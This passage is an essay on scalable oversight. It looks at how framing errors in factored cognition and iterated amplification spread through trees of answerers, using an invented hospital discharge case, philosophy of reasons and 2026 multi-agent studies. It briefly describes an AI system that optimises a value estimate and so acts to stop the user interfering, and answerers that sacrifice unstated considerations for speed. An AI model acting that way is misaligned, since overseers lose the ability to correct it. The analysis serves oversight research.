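# Framing errors at the root of factored moral deliberation, and whether they can be corrected from below

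## Splitting a moral question among many answerers

Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into smaller ones, giving each to a person or AI model that sees only part of the problem, and combining the answers. AI safety researchers have studied it since the 2010s as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too large for one person to check. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists its best-known form, iterated amplification, in a major cluster of techniques for keeping very capable systems controllable. The person who splits the question decides which facts anybody will look at. A framing error is a fault in how that person poses or splits the original question. The most common one is leaving out a consideration, meaning a fact that counts morally for or against an option, or that changes how much another fact counts.

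In an invented case, Mr A, who is 84, occupies a hospital bed that another patient needs. The hospital asks whether it should move him to a nursing home this week to free the bed. The decomposer, the person or model that splits the question, sends a different subquestion to each of three answerers. Each answerer sees only its own subquestion and the papers that go with it.

| Answerer | Subquestion | Papers in the slice | Answer |
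|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Would the home care for Mr A better than the ward does? | Mr A's care assessment | Yes, somewhat better |
| 2 | How much would the patient waiting for the bed gain? | The waiting patient's notes | A great deal |
| 3 | What would the move save? | Daily costs of the ward and the home | A substantial sum |

All three answers are correct, and the decomposer concludes from them that the hospital should move Mr A. But nobody asked what Mr A wants or whether anyone had promised him anything. He has refused to go, and a doctor promised him that he could stay until his sister arrived.

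The refusal left a trace, meaning evidence of an omitted consideration in some answerer's slice. A nurse wrote in the care assessment, which only answerer 1 sees, that Mr A asks every day when he can go home. This is weak evidence, since a man can long for his own house and still accept a nursing home, but a careful reader might wonder whether anyone had asked him. The promise left no trace. The framing error is reaching a verdict without weighing the refusal or the promise, though neither has to settle the matter. If the waiting patient is ill enough, the hospital may be right to move Mr A against his wishes and break the doctor's word.

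### Amplification, HCH and distillation

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, the non-profit that ran much of the early work, introduces amplification with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but runs so fast that its answer comes back immediately. With this help, you could answer many more questions than you could alone. If each copy can call on 100 copies of its own, the second level has 10,000 copies and the third a million. The questions form a tree, with the original question at its root.

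Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification as a route to safe AI, named the ideal version in 2016. A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine to consult. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* puts the same idea in notation. H is a worker with 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H:

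f(x, n) = H(x, H limited to n calls)

HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound. Nobody could run it, but researchers use it to reason about what amplification would produce with unlimited computing power.

Distillation makes it practical to approximate a large tree. A tree grows exponentially with its depth, so developers train a model to give in one step the answer that a small tree gave in many. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, describes the procedure as a loop that repeats one line: A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)). A person H works with several copies of the current model A, training produces a faster model that imitates the group, and the person then works with copies of the new model. The summary compares this to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose developers trained a network to predict the moves that a slow search would settle on. In 2018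 Ought's researchers thought that distillation in rich subjects would need much better machine learning than they had. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* now gives the few resources that distillation needs as a reason why safety methods built on it might be surprisingly workable.

### What happens at one node

A node is a point in the tree where someone receives a question and returns a reply. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out the steps. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help to answer it. A copy of the model, X, returns an answer A₁. H then writes Q₂, and the exchange continues for k rounds, a number that the researchers fix in advance. Finally H writes an answer A. The full record of the node is

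(Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

In the hospital example, k is 3. The decomposer receives the question about Mr A, sends the care question with the care assessment attached, and reads that the home would be somewhat better. It then sends the bed question, followed by the cost question. Each answer arrives before the next subquestion goes out, so the decomposer can change what it asks next. If answerer 1 had added that Mr A keeps asking to go home, the decomposer might have used the second round to ask about his wishes. But answerer 1 was asked to compare the care in two places, and could do so fully without mentioning this.

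Any answerer may also split its question again. Answerer 1 could have one copy compare night staffing and another compare the risk of falls. A copy that receives only two staffing rotas cannot infer that the tree concerns a man who wants to go home.

The last step at the node is recombination, in which the parent turns the answers to its subquestions into its own answer. Most of the open moral judgment happens here. The hospital's decomposer has to decide how much the waiting patient's gain should count against the strain of a move on a man of 84, and whether the savings should count at all. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that combining answers usually takes value judgments as well as facts. They have no outside measure of a good answer, because the goal is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the answers. They hope that X will learn H's values in the same process that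 makes it competent. But training does not expose a decomposer that overlooks a promise the way losing a game exposes a Go program that overlooks a strong reply.

Training can then spread the omission. To save human effort, Christiano and colleagues train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H will ask and how H will combine the answers. If H never asks what patients want, an accurate H′ will leave that question out too. X learns only from pairs of questions and final answers, not from the tree of subquestions. The paper allows that X may find its own, more holistic way of solving a problem, but X would still be trained on verdicts reached without anyone weighing a patient's refusal.

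The paper's experiments provide little evidence about any of this, as its authors acknowledge. They used five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a fixed program split the questions in place of a person. The program could return a question mark instead of an answer when the replies from below were inconsistent or inconclusive. The three replies about Mr A are consistent and conclusive, so a signal of that kind would not appear.

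A better decomposer could have done more, as examples in the literature show. To compare two designs for a public transit system, Christiano and colleagues have H ask how useful each design is, what each costs, and whether a search turns up any risks or possible problems. The request for a search does not presuppose what the problems are. In a talk on delegating open-ended work, Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, used the example of choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. His subquestions include which factors people discuss in the ten most relevant Reddit posts and which factors the latest clinical trial mentions. He asks how the options compare on those factors only after these questions.

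A subquestion of that sort would probably have caught Mr A's refusal, because any general list of factors in moving a patient includes the patient's wishes. It would have been less useful for catching the promise, because forum posts and clinical trials cover considerations that recur across patients, not a doctor's promise to one man about his sister. The person asking about laser surgery is also the one who will have it, so the root question already reflects his preferences. The hospital's question is about Mr A, but he had no part in asking it.

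So splitting a question doesn't force the omission. A good tree for this case needs only two more subquestions, but HCH can use it only if someone at the root thinks of that split. For amplification, Christiano and colleagues require only that the subanswers "help *at all*", since any improvement over a single copy of X gives a usable training signal. The hospital's three answers probably meet that requirement, because they give the decomposer far more information about care, need and cost than a snap judgment would have used.

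### Why each answerer sees so little

The designers of these schemes have several reasons for not giving every answerer the whole file, even though that seems like the obvious fix. Some of these reasons apply to Mr A better than others.

One reason to split a question is its size. Christiano and colleagues have in mind questions about a hundred-page design document, or tasks with more material than any expert could take in. They let H look at small parts as needed, and hope that H can split the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the material, down to isolated facts. One person could read all of Mr A's file, so this reason is weak here. It would be stronger if the hospital were setting a policy for every patient over 80. The hope also rests on a more troubling assumption, that it may be possible to split a question without having read everything. That is often true for sums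 and searches, but in a moral case an unread page may contain the fact that shows which question to ask.

Another reason is that Ought wanted to train models on deliberation itself, and the only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. If one person works on a case for a week, much of the reasoning builds up unrecorded in their head. Short, isolated sessions prevent this. They also test whether small contributions add up, which is why Ought's definition specifies contributors "who don't know the big picture". Factored cognition deliberately removes the knowledge of the whole job that people dividing up work in most organisations share.

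Showing each answerer only a small part of the question may also protect the answerers. A long, clever input could manipulate a person or a model into behaving badly. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano hopes that a group can break a big query into pieces too simple to carry such an attack. This aim also leads to limits on the length of inputs.

Commercial systems have adopted the same structure for speed. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reported that Anthropic's Research feature uses a lead agent that plans a strategy and launches several subagents to search in parallel. In June 2025, Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, quoted the company's explanation that each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take in at once) and condenses what matters most for the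 lead agent. Condensing tends to remove details such as a nurse's aside about an old man asking to go home.

Ought's researchers recognized early that splitting up a question has drawbacks. In their taxonomy, they write that if the person at the top of the tree makes a serious mistake, the overall answer will be wrong. They also describe a tree in which every worker does well in the context they see and nobody makes a visible mistake, but some failures go unnoticed because no one sees the whole. They propose fixes such as letting workers inspect the tree and send one another follow-up messages.

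### Considered judgment as the standard

Christiano meant HCH to define a person's considered judgment, as well as to answer hard questions. His earlier essay *Implementing our considered judgment* tries to define the right answer to any question precisely enough for a machine to act on it. Suppose a person spends a few days on a question Q with all the usual tools, plus an oracle J that immediately answers any further question. Let R[Q, J] be the answer the person reaches. J reflects the person's considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that thinking every question through with J's help leads to the answers J already gives. Christiano calls this a reflective equilibrium, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer partly at random. HCH uses the same idea, with Hugh's machine as J. In 2016 Christiano called HCH the best way he then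 had to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, and said that it had plenty of problems.

His simplest example is chess. To learn whether White can win, the person asks the oracle about the position after each possible move, and the questions end in checkmates that anyone can recognise. If the lower answers are right, so is the upper one. The rules of chess determine every possible move, but no rule lists the considerations in Mr A's case, and deciding what belongs on that list is a large part of the judgment. Moral questions are therefore a hard test of HCH, but a fair one, because they hold the scheme to its own standard. Most people who read everything about Mr A would count his refusal and the doctor's promise. If a tree made of copies of such a person tells the hospital to move him without weighing either, it has failed to reproduce that person's considered judgment.

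Christiano expected people to use the oracle to catch their own oversights, and his list of things to ask it includes "considerations I may have overlooked." This helps only to the extent that the copies think of things the original did not. If a person and all the copies habitually forget about promises, J = R[J] can still hold, and the equilibrium will neglect promises too. Christiano raises a similar worry about a four-year-old, whose considered judgment on political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction. He thinks adults are probably different because they know to ask how they should approach a question.

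Some facts also can't be discovered through any amount of reflection. His example is the exact weight of Mars, and the promise to Mr A is another. But he points out that the right answer to "What should I do?" may be to run an experiment. For the hospital, the equivalent is to talk to Mr A and his doctors before deciding.

When the decomposer has not thought of that, the tree can still arrive at it if an answerer with one slice notices that the question leaves something out, and that objection gets back to the root, where somebody can ask what is missing. Any route by which an objection can travel upward is an escalation channel. Answerer 1 has one line in a care assessment to go on, but an answerer would have to raise the possibility of the promise without any evidence.

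## How an omission at the root distorts the answers below it

The hospital's decomposer never asked about Mr A's refusal or the doctor's promise. A decomposer can do as much harm by asking for the wrong thing, or by asking all the right questions and then combining the answers under a rule that ignores some of them. Each of these errors affects the lower answers differently, so which questions the hospital has to ask again depends on which error it made.

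### Omissions, wrong aims and rules that ignore an answer

An omission usually leaves the answers below it correct, as it did in Mr A's case. The problem arises when the decomposer reads the three replies together and finds three points in favour of the move and none against. Nobody searched for points against it, but the replies look the same as if somebody had searched and found none.

A wrong aim changes the answers themselves. Suppose the hospital asks how to free the bed by Friday, instead of whether to move Mr A. An answerer who comes across his refusal will treat it as an obstacle and, trying to be helpful, might suggest moving him early in the morning, before he is fully awake and before his sister arrives. The answerer has then found the facts that the question left out, but used them against Mr A.

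A decomposer can also ask what Mr A wants, get the right answer, and lose it when recombining the answers. For example, the hospital's discharge form might add up scores for care, need and cost, with no box for a refusal. Or it might use a patient's wishes only to break ties, so that a refusal has no effect unless the other scores balance. The answerers can't detect this because they never see the form. A trained model could have the same fault. If H′, the model that imitates the decomposer, had seen only willing patients in training, it would have had no chance to learn how a refusal affects the decision.

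### Splitting "What should I do?"

A wrong aim can be hard to spot because the wrong question may closely resemble the right one. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of an AI system deciding what it should do for a user. It first asks what the user wants, and an answerer returns some representation of the user's values, V. It then asks which behaviour is best according to V.

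In a discussion of the post, Christiano called the second subquestion "kind of obviously broken", though the approach looks like a sensible way to serve somebody. V is only an estimate, and the behaviour that is best according to V does not include finding out whether V is right. If the subquestion were instead what the system should do given a guess about the user, checking the guess would have some value.

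Christiano was also worried about control. He wants AI systems to be corrigible, which means roughly that they help the user and leave the user able to correct them. A system that works backwards from V, asking what steps would achieve it, might find that one step is to make sure the user can't interfere. Christiano thought the question itself was bad, and that neither a better model of the user nor gentler optimisation would solve this.

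His repair changes only a few words, so that the system asks what it should do, given that V is its best guess about the user's values. The answerer now knows that V may be mistaken and whose values it is a guess about. The word "should" also leaves room for reasons that V does not contain. In the hospital example, the broken version would list what Mr A likes (quiet, company, good food) and then ask which building has more of it. The answer may well be the nursing home. Someone who instead asked what to do, given this guess about his likes, would have a reason to go and talk to him.

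Repairing the wording once, near the root, isn't enough. Christiano says the system should ask for the fastest way to make the user toast corrigibly, or for the fastest way together with its pros and cons, but never for the fastest way alone. He adds that an answerer should work out the pros and cons while devising the method. If one answerer looks only for speed and another reviews the result, the first will favour methods that save time by sacrificing whatever the instructions left out, and the reviewer will have to catch every such shortcut. For the same reason, a hospital that cares about Mr A's wishes can't mention them once at the top and then ask a copy for the quickest way to get him into an ambulance.

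Christiano expects that a tree that carries the caveat everywhere would have to be bigger to perform as well as one that doesn't, but he hopes this disadvantage would mostly disappear once developers distil the tree into a single model. He said that carrying the caveat through the whole process looked feasible, but that he wasn't sure.

The computer engineer Wei Dai, who knew Christiano's scheme well, misread the example. He assumed that any representation of the user's values would include uncertainty about them, and that an answerer asked for the best behaviour would take that uncertainty into account. Leaving it out seemed to him too obvious a mistake to be what Christiano had in mind, so he concluded that the example was about giving more priority to keeping the user in control. Christiano replied that even uncertainty was not enough, because the answerer can't tell what would count as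 useful evidence about the values unless it also knows that V is meant to be *the user's* values. Wei Dai guessed that more than 80% of readers had been confused too. Christiano agreed that the passage was confusing, and said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible.

Wei Dai had supplied the missing caveat himself, as charitable readers do. In a tree, this habit would produce sensible answers to some badly worded subquestions, but it would also hide the bad wording from the parent, who would send the same wording to another answerer who might take it literally. Wei Dai expected literal readers to be common. He argued that an overseer who handles requests only in small pieces loses much of what people know about language and about one another, and will misinterpret requests without realising it. One exchange between two people is weak evidence of how often this would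 happen. Still, both of them could read the whole post and question each other at length, which answerers in a tree usually can't do.

Christiano described V as containing entries more complicated than wants with fixed weights. For example, in one type of situation the user mostly cares about y, but this might change if the system could influence z. Mr A's refusal seems to work like this. It counts against the move, and it may also change how much the other considerations count.

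### Mr A's case with numbers

Some invented scores illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose better care scores +2 in favour of the move, the waiting patient's gain +4 and the savings +1. Someone then discovers the refusal and scores it −5.

| Consideration | Refusal left out | Refusal added as a separate item | Refusal also changes other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better care for Mr A | +2 | +2 | 0 |
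| Waiting patient's gain | +4 | +4 | +2 |
| Savings | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Mr A's refusal | | −5 | −5 |
| Total | +7 | +2 | −2 |

If the refusal is just one more item on the list, the hospital should still move him, though the case for doing so is weaker. If the refusal also cancels the care benefit and halves the weight of the freed bed, the hospital should leave him where he is.

The cancelled care benefit has an ordinary factual explanation. If the home's advantage consists of physiotherapy, shared meals and a garden, a man who refuses to be there may get nothing from any of them. Halving the bed's value is more open to dispute, because the other patient needs the bed just as badly whether or not Mr A agrees to leave. But many people think a benefit counts for less when the only way to get it is to override somebody's refusal. For anyone who disagrees, the bed stays at +4 and the total is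 exactly 0.

The difference between the two treatments of the refusal is easy to state in a formula. Let xᵢ be 1 if fact i is present and 0 if it is absent, and let wᵢ be its weight. Without interactions, the case for moving Mr A is

V = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

and the hospital should move him if V is above zero. With interactions between pairs of facts, it is

V = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where wᵢⱼ is the extra amount that facts i and j contribute when they occur together. With C for better care, B for the freed bed, S for savings and R for the refusal, the scores in the last column of the table come from

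V = 2C + 4B + S − 5R − 2CR − 2BR

The total is 7 when R is 0 and −2 when R is 1. A decomposer who only adds the refusal to the list includes −5R but misses the last two terms.

Giving the refusal a bigger weight, −9, would also bring Mr A's total down to −2, but it would give the wrong verdict for other patients. Suppose another man is just like Mr A, except that the person waiting is sicker, so the bed is worth +7. If a refusal cancels the care benefit and halves the value of the bed, the total is 0 + 3.5 + 1 − 5 = −0.5, and the hospital should leave him where he is. With a separate weight of −9, the total is 2 + 7 + 1 − 9 = +1, and the hospital should move him. A model that learned from Mr A's corrected case could therefore match the verdict without learning how a refusal changes the value of the other considerations.

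A tree in which nobody compares the subanswers until the end suits the simpler formula. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, states the condition the formula depends on, which philosophers call separability. Reasons are separable if anyone can assess the weight of each one without knowing about the others. A decomposer also assumes separability when sending care, need and cost to three answerers who can't see one another's answers. Only the parent can supply the interaction terms, and the parent has only the short replies. The reply "Yes, somewhat better" leaves out the fact that the better care depends on Mr A's cooperation.

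### Whether reasons have fixed weights

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether reasons are separable in this way. Jonathan Dancy thinks they are not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he defends the holism of reasons, the doctrine that a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason for it in another, or even a reason against it. In one of his examples, the fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the red appearance is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. The appearance no longer supports "red" at all, which is different from supporting "red" but being outweighed by stronger evidence.

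The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark to distinguish several ways context can affect a reason. The remark's humour is a reason to make it, but the fact that it would offend somebody may defeat that reason. A receptive audience enables the humour to count as a reason, and an unduly sombre mood intensifies it. Other facts may attenuate, or weaken, a reason. In these terms, Mr A's refusal defeats the care benefit and attenuates the waiting patient's gain.

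Mr A's refusal may also enable the doctor's promise to count. Dancy points out that a promise made under duress may give no reason to keep it. The absence of duress enables a promise to count without itself being a reason to keep it. Similarly, if Mr A changed his mind and wanted to leave, he could release the doctor from the promise, and it would no longer count against the move. So an answerer who learned only about the promise couldn't tell how much weight to give it.

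Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, named the mistake of assuming that moral factors simply add up. He was criticizing the common practice of finding that a difference doesn't matter in one pair of cases and concluding that it doesn't matter anywhere. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, explains the objection through James Rachels's argument about euthanasia. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither seems worse than the other, so Rachels infers that the difference between killing and letting die can't matter in euthanasia either. The inference works only if that difference contributes the same amount in every case. A hospital would make the same assumption if it calculated the value of a freed bed from patients who had left willingly and then used that figure for Mr A.

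In a later essay, *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) separates listing the morally relevant factors from working out how they interact and which outweighs which. Asking somebody to list considerations the hospital may have overlooked helps only with the listing.

Defenders of fixed weights and principles have good replies, one of which is to add conditions to each reason. If promises made under duress don't count, the full reason for keeping a promise is "I promised, freely, to do something that isn't immoral", and perhaps that reason always counts. Dancy answers that the longer statement only guarantees that there is a reason somewhere inside it. But it hardly matters who is right when splitting a question. Even if the real consideration is "a bed freed with the occupant's agreement", the answerer who scores the bed still has to know whether Mr A agrees.

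Others accept that everyday reasons vary but look for a fixed core beneath them. W. D. Ross found it in basic duties such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and Roger Crisp has proposed the virtues. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. He also finds it hard to see some principles as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. Dancy doubts that the virtues are fixed, since wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate without that being a reason to do it.

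John Horty's example of deciding whether to run, which Keeling analyses, shows why the distinction between ultimate and other reasons matters. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. In a stricter version, you should run if it is both hot and raining or neither, and stay in if it is only one of them. Suppose each fact scores 1 if present and −1 if absent, heat has weight w₁ and rain w₂, and a negative weighted total means staying in. Staying in when it is only hot requires w₁ − w₂ < 0, and staying in when it is only raining requires −w₁ + w₂ < 0. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 < 0, so no pair of fixed weights can satisfy both. A defender of adding can reply that the ultimate reason is how unpleasant the run would be, rather than the heat or rain, and that this may have a fixed weight.

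Keeling accepts that this kind of reply is not obviously ad hoc. But in some cases one ought to act if at least one of two facts holds, and in others only if both do. Keeling's main objection is that the additive model can represent either kind of case but not both.

The appeal to ultimate reasons would help a decomposer who could find them. The hospital could ask separately about Mr A's welfare, the other patient's welfare and respect for Mr A's choices. It would still have to mention his refusal in the question about his welfare as well as the one about his choices, because nobody can judge how he would fare in the home without knowing that he doesn't want to be there.

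Brown defends additivity more directly, by arguing that Kagan's objection applies only to a careless version of it. On the careless version, the value of X and Y together is the value of X plus the value of Y. Let Y be X, and the value of X has to equal twice itself, so everything is worth zero. The formula has counted the overlap between the two parts twice. Brown's corrected version is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

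This is consistent with Kant's view, as Brown presents it, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. But it is little help to someone splitting up a question. If X is "Mr A refuses to go" and Y is "the waiting patient gets the bed", the remaining part is "either Mr A does not refuse, or the waiting patient gets the bed". No answerer could score that without thinking about both facts at once. Brown thinks the values of such fragments make no practical difference, because only things that can exist on their own matter.

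In *Is value additive?*, Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, while noting that it seems unpopular in both ethics and economics.

Even if holism is true, a finite set of principles might describe how reasons, defeaters and enablers behave, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Kant arguably held something like this about happiness, which counts in favour of an action only when the action is consistent with the moral law. Selim Berker argues that if no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, it becomes hard to explain what it means for a fact to "count in favour" of anything. If either is right, a decomposer could in principle use a table of known interactions, and "the patient refuses" would be an obvious entry.

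The hospital doesn't have to settle this debate, because even philosophers who believe in a fixed core of reasons usually accept that the everyday considerations around it vary with context. Decomposers mostly ask about these everyday considerations.

### Which answers to ask again

Once someone at the root learns of the refusal, they can use the formula with interactions to find which earlier answers can be kept, namely those whose interaction term with the new fact is zero. Answerer 3's reply can be kept because the daily costs of the ward and the home are the same whether or not Mr A agrees to go. The care comparison does depend on whether he agrees, so answerer 1 should be told of the refusal and asked again whether the home would be better for a man who doesn't want to live there.

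How to treat answerer 2's reply depends on what the decomposer asked for. If answerer 2 said only that the waiting patient would gain "a great deal", that description is still correct, and the parent can keep it and reconsider how much the gain should count. If answerer 2 gave the score of +4, the decomposer has to ask for a new score, because the old one included a judgment about importance that answerer 2 made without knowing about the refusal. This is a reason for decomposers to ask for facts and weights separately where they can.

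The correction may have to extend to lower levels of the tree. If answerer 1 had split the care question into night staffing and the risk of falls, the staffing answer would still hold. The answer on falls might not, since a distressed man who keeps trying to leave is more likely to fall. A tree would need some way to mark such answers as out of date.

With three sibling questions and one new fact, there are only three pairs to check, so the simplest policy is to ask all three questions again. Doing this for a hundred siblings takes much more work, and checking pairs can miss interactions among three or more considerations. For example, the refusal and the promise together may affect the value of the freed bed in a way that neither does alone. A decomposer who saves effort by leaving most answers in place assumes that these further interactions are small.

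Correcting a wrong aim takes more work than correcting an omission. If the hospital asked how to free the bed by Friday, every answerer worked towards that end, so the decomposer should assume that none of the advice is safe to reuse, though bare facts such as the daily cost of a bed may still be usable. If the discharge form had no box for refusals, the answers may all be fine, and the hospital can begin by changing the form. It has to repeat subquestions only where the refusal changes how useful the other answers are. Both approaches assume that a correction can reach the root and change it, which is disputed.

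### Silent errors in systems of agents

Two studies from 2026 measured how errors and omissions spread when AI agents work in stages or divide a task among themselves. Neither concerns moral questions, so they are useful mainly for showing how mistakes that trigger no warning differ from those that do.

In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work through chains of arithmetic in which later stages used the results of earlier ones. They planted one error at the first stage and counted how many later stages it corrupted. When the error caused no visible failure, as with a false value in the model's context or an ambiguous instruction, the average number of corrupted stages rose with the length of the chain, from 0.93 in a chain of three to 1.85, 2.80, 3.63 and 4.67 in chains of four, five, six and seven. When the planted error was a broken tool, the average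 was zero at every length, because the model did the calculation by hand.

Much of the rise follows from the design, as the researchers acknowledge. A stage that receives a wrong number and calculates correctly will pass on another wrong number, so three of the four silent errors corrupted every later stage that they could. The chain was also a single model working in steps, not separate agents. The repair results are more informative. Retrying a stage while the silent error was still present reproduced the error. When the researchers gave the model a trusted value from the previous stage and allowed it to correct itself, it recovered from 67% of the silent errors, compared with 8% when it was allowed to correct itself but had no trusted value.

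For Mr A, retrying would mean asking the same three questions and getting the same three correct answers. The decomposer needs something from outside the tree, such as a conversation with him. The comparison with the arithmetic chain is limited, because false numbers pass from one stage to the next in the chain, while in the hospital no answer is false and the omission affects all the sibling questions at once.

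In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied delegation between separate agents by giving 354 programming tasks to each of three coding systems, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code. A main agent decided when to create subagents and what to tell them. Annotators read all 1,062 runs and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. In 23 of these failures (2.9%), a subagent's instructions left out something the task required. In another 16 (2.0%), the main agent left a necessary piece of work unassigned. Agents overwrote shared files far more often, in 213 instances.

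These low figures are only mildly reassuring. The annotators were looking for coordination failures, and they compared each run with one in which the same system did the same task without subagents. If the system overlooked a requirement both times, the omission would probably not be counted. Programming tasks also come with specifications and tests, which make omissions easier to find than in a moral case. Some omissions still passed the tests. In one task, the finished package had to export certain information about itself, but the main agent never told the responsible subagent to update the export list. The subagent returned the file unchanged, and the package passed every test.

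In five instances, subagents built related parts without agreeing on how they should fit together. One wrote a function that returned file permissions as a whole number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". Each piece made sense on its own, as do the hospital answers about care and need. The main agent had to reconcile the two versions after the first combined test run reported nine failures, but a decomposer who adds up moral scores has no such test to run.

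In one case, a subagent did notice an omission made above it. Kimi Code was rebuilding a package called verifiers, and its main agent divided the utilities, documentation, examples and several other parts among five subagents but assigned the core module to none of them. One subagent later reported that it could not test its work end to end because that module was missing, though the package Kimi Code submitted still passed none of the official tests. The subagent noticed the omission because the missing module obstructed its own task, whereas a subagent can compare the care in two buildings without knowing about Mr A's refusal.

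## What an answerer can detect from one part of a case

The three answerers in Mr A's case face no obstacle like the missing core module that obstructed that subagent, so an answerer could notice the missing refusal or promise only in some other way.

### Three ways to notice an omission

An answerer might find a trace of the missing consideration in its part of the case. It might notice that the papers contain something the question leaves out, or lack something needed to answer it. Or it might mention a consideration that it knows such cases usually involve, without any evidence that it applies to this one.

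Answerer 1 could use all three. The nurse's line that Mr A asks every day when he can go home is a trace of his refusal. It is also a mismatch, because the question is only about which place would care for him better. Anyone who knows hospitals knows that staff normally ask patients before moving them and that doctors sometimes make promises to patients. The care assessment contains no trace of the promise, so only this general knowledge could lead answerer 1 to it.

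The other two answerers have much less information. Answerer 2 has the waiting patient's notes and a question about what that patient would gain from "the bed", which it may assume is empty. Answerer 3 has two daily costs and a question about what "the move" would save, which could mean relocating a whole service. Both may be unaware that anyone is being moved. Answerer 3 could notice that daily costs leave out the ambulance, but that would only improve its estimate of the savings. Answerer 2 would have to ask who is in the bed now even to come close to discovering the refusal, and that has no bearing on the question it received.

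People use general knowledge of this kind less than one might hope. In *Fault Trees*, a study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, participants evaluated diagrams of the reasons a car might not start, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, with one branch for "all other problems". Some diagrams had fewer branches, but participants were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, participants who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but even they did not fully adjust for the missing branches.

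People also don't necessarily notice that they have only part of a case. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments on one side. They rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence to decide as highly as the control group did, and were slightly more confident in their recommendations (71 out of 100, compared with 65). Reading only the case for merging raised the share who recommended it by 33 percentage points, and reading only the case against lowered it by 32. Like the one-sided articles, a care assessment that doesn't mention a promise gives no sign that anything is missing.

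### The limit on detection

If a slice looks the same whether or not a consideration is present, no answerer, however capable, can flag that consideration more often when it is present. Answerer 3 receives the same two daily costs whether Mr A refuses to go or is eager to, so it will object equally often either way.

Usually a consideration makes some slices more likely and others less likely. Let P₁(s) be the probability that the answerer receives slice s when the consideration is present, P₀(s) the probability when it is absent, and f(s) the probability that the answerer raises a flag on seeing s. The gain in flag rate, meaning how much more often the answerer flags when the consideration is present, is

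gain = Σₛ f(s) [P₁(s) − P₀(s)]

This is largest when the answerer flags every slice that is more likely with the consideration than without it, and no others. The gain is then the sum of the positive differences, which equals

TV(P₁, P₀) = ½ Σₛ |P₁(s) − P₀(s)|

This is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no slice can occur under both. The following example uses invented figures for care assessments.

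| What the assessment records | Patients who refuse to move | Patients who accept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks to go home | 30% | 10% | +20 |
| Nothing about the patient's wishes | 65% | 60% | +5 |
| Speaks well of the nursing home | 5% | 30% | −25 |

The distance is half of 20 + 5 + 25, or 25 percentage points. To achieve that gain, an answerer has to flag every assessment that mentions going home and every one that doesn't mention the patient's wishes. It then flags 95% of the patients who refuse and 70% of those who accept. An answerer that flags only the assessments that mention going home has a smaller gain of 20 points, but it flags just 10% of the patients who accept. If one patient in five refuses, then out of 100 patients the first answerer flags 19 who refuse and 56 who accept, while the second flags 6 who refuse and 8 who accept. Asking a patient takes a few minutes,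 so a hospital might well prefer the first answerer despite its additional false alarms.

An objection can also be useful when the gain is zero. Suppose answerer 1 always adds "check whether anyone has promised the patient anything". It adds this equally often with and without a promise, so it can't tell the two kinds of case apart. Following the advice would still lead the hospital to the doctor's promise to Mr A, though the hospital would also ask an unnecessary question about many other patients. But general knowledge suggests many things to check, and a large tree would produce more suggestions than anyone could follow up.

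Similarly, a parent that sees only the replies can't distinguish the cases any better than someone who has read all the slices behind them.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about certifying that a list is complete. The reviewer in the proof can name any item and learn, without error, whether it belongs on the list. If two possible complete lists differ only in items the reviewer never names, the reviewer gets the same answers under both. So a reviewer who can't check every possible item, and doesn't know how many items belong on the list, can't certify that nothing is missing, but may still notice an omission. For the hospital, this means that an answerer's objection can be informative, but the absence of objections never proves that the decomposer thought of everything.

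### How far short of the limit readers fall

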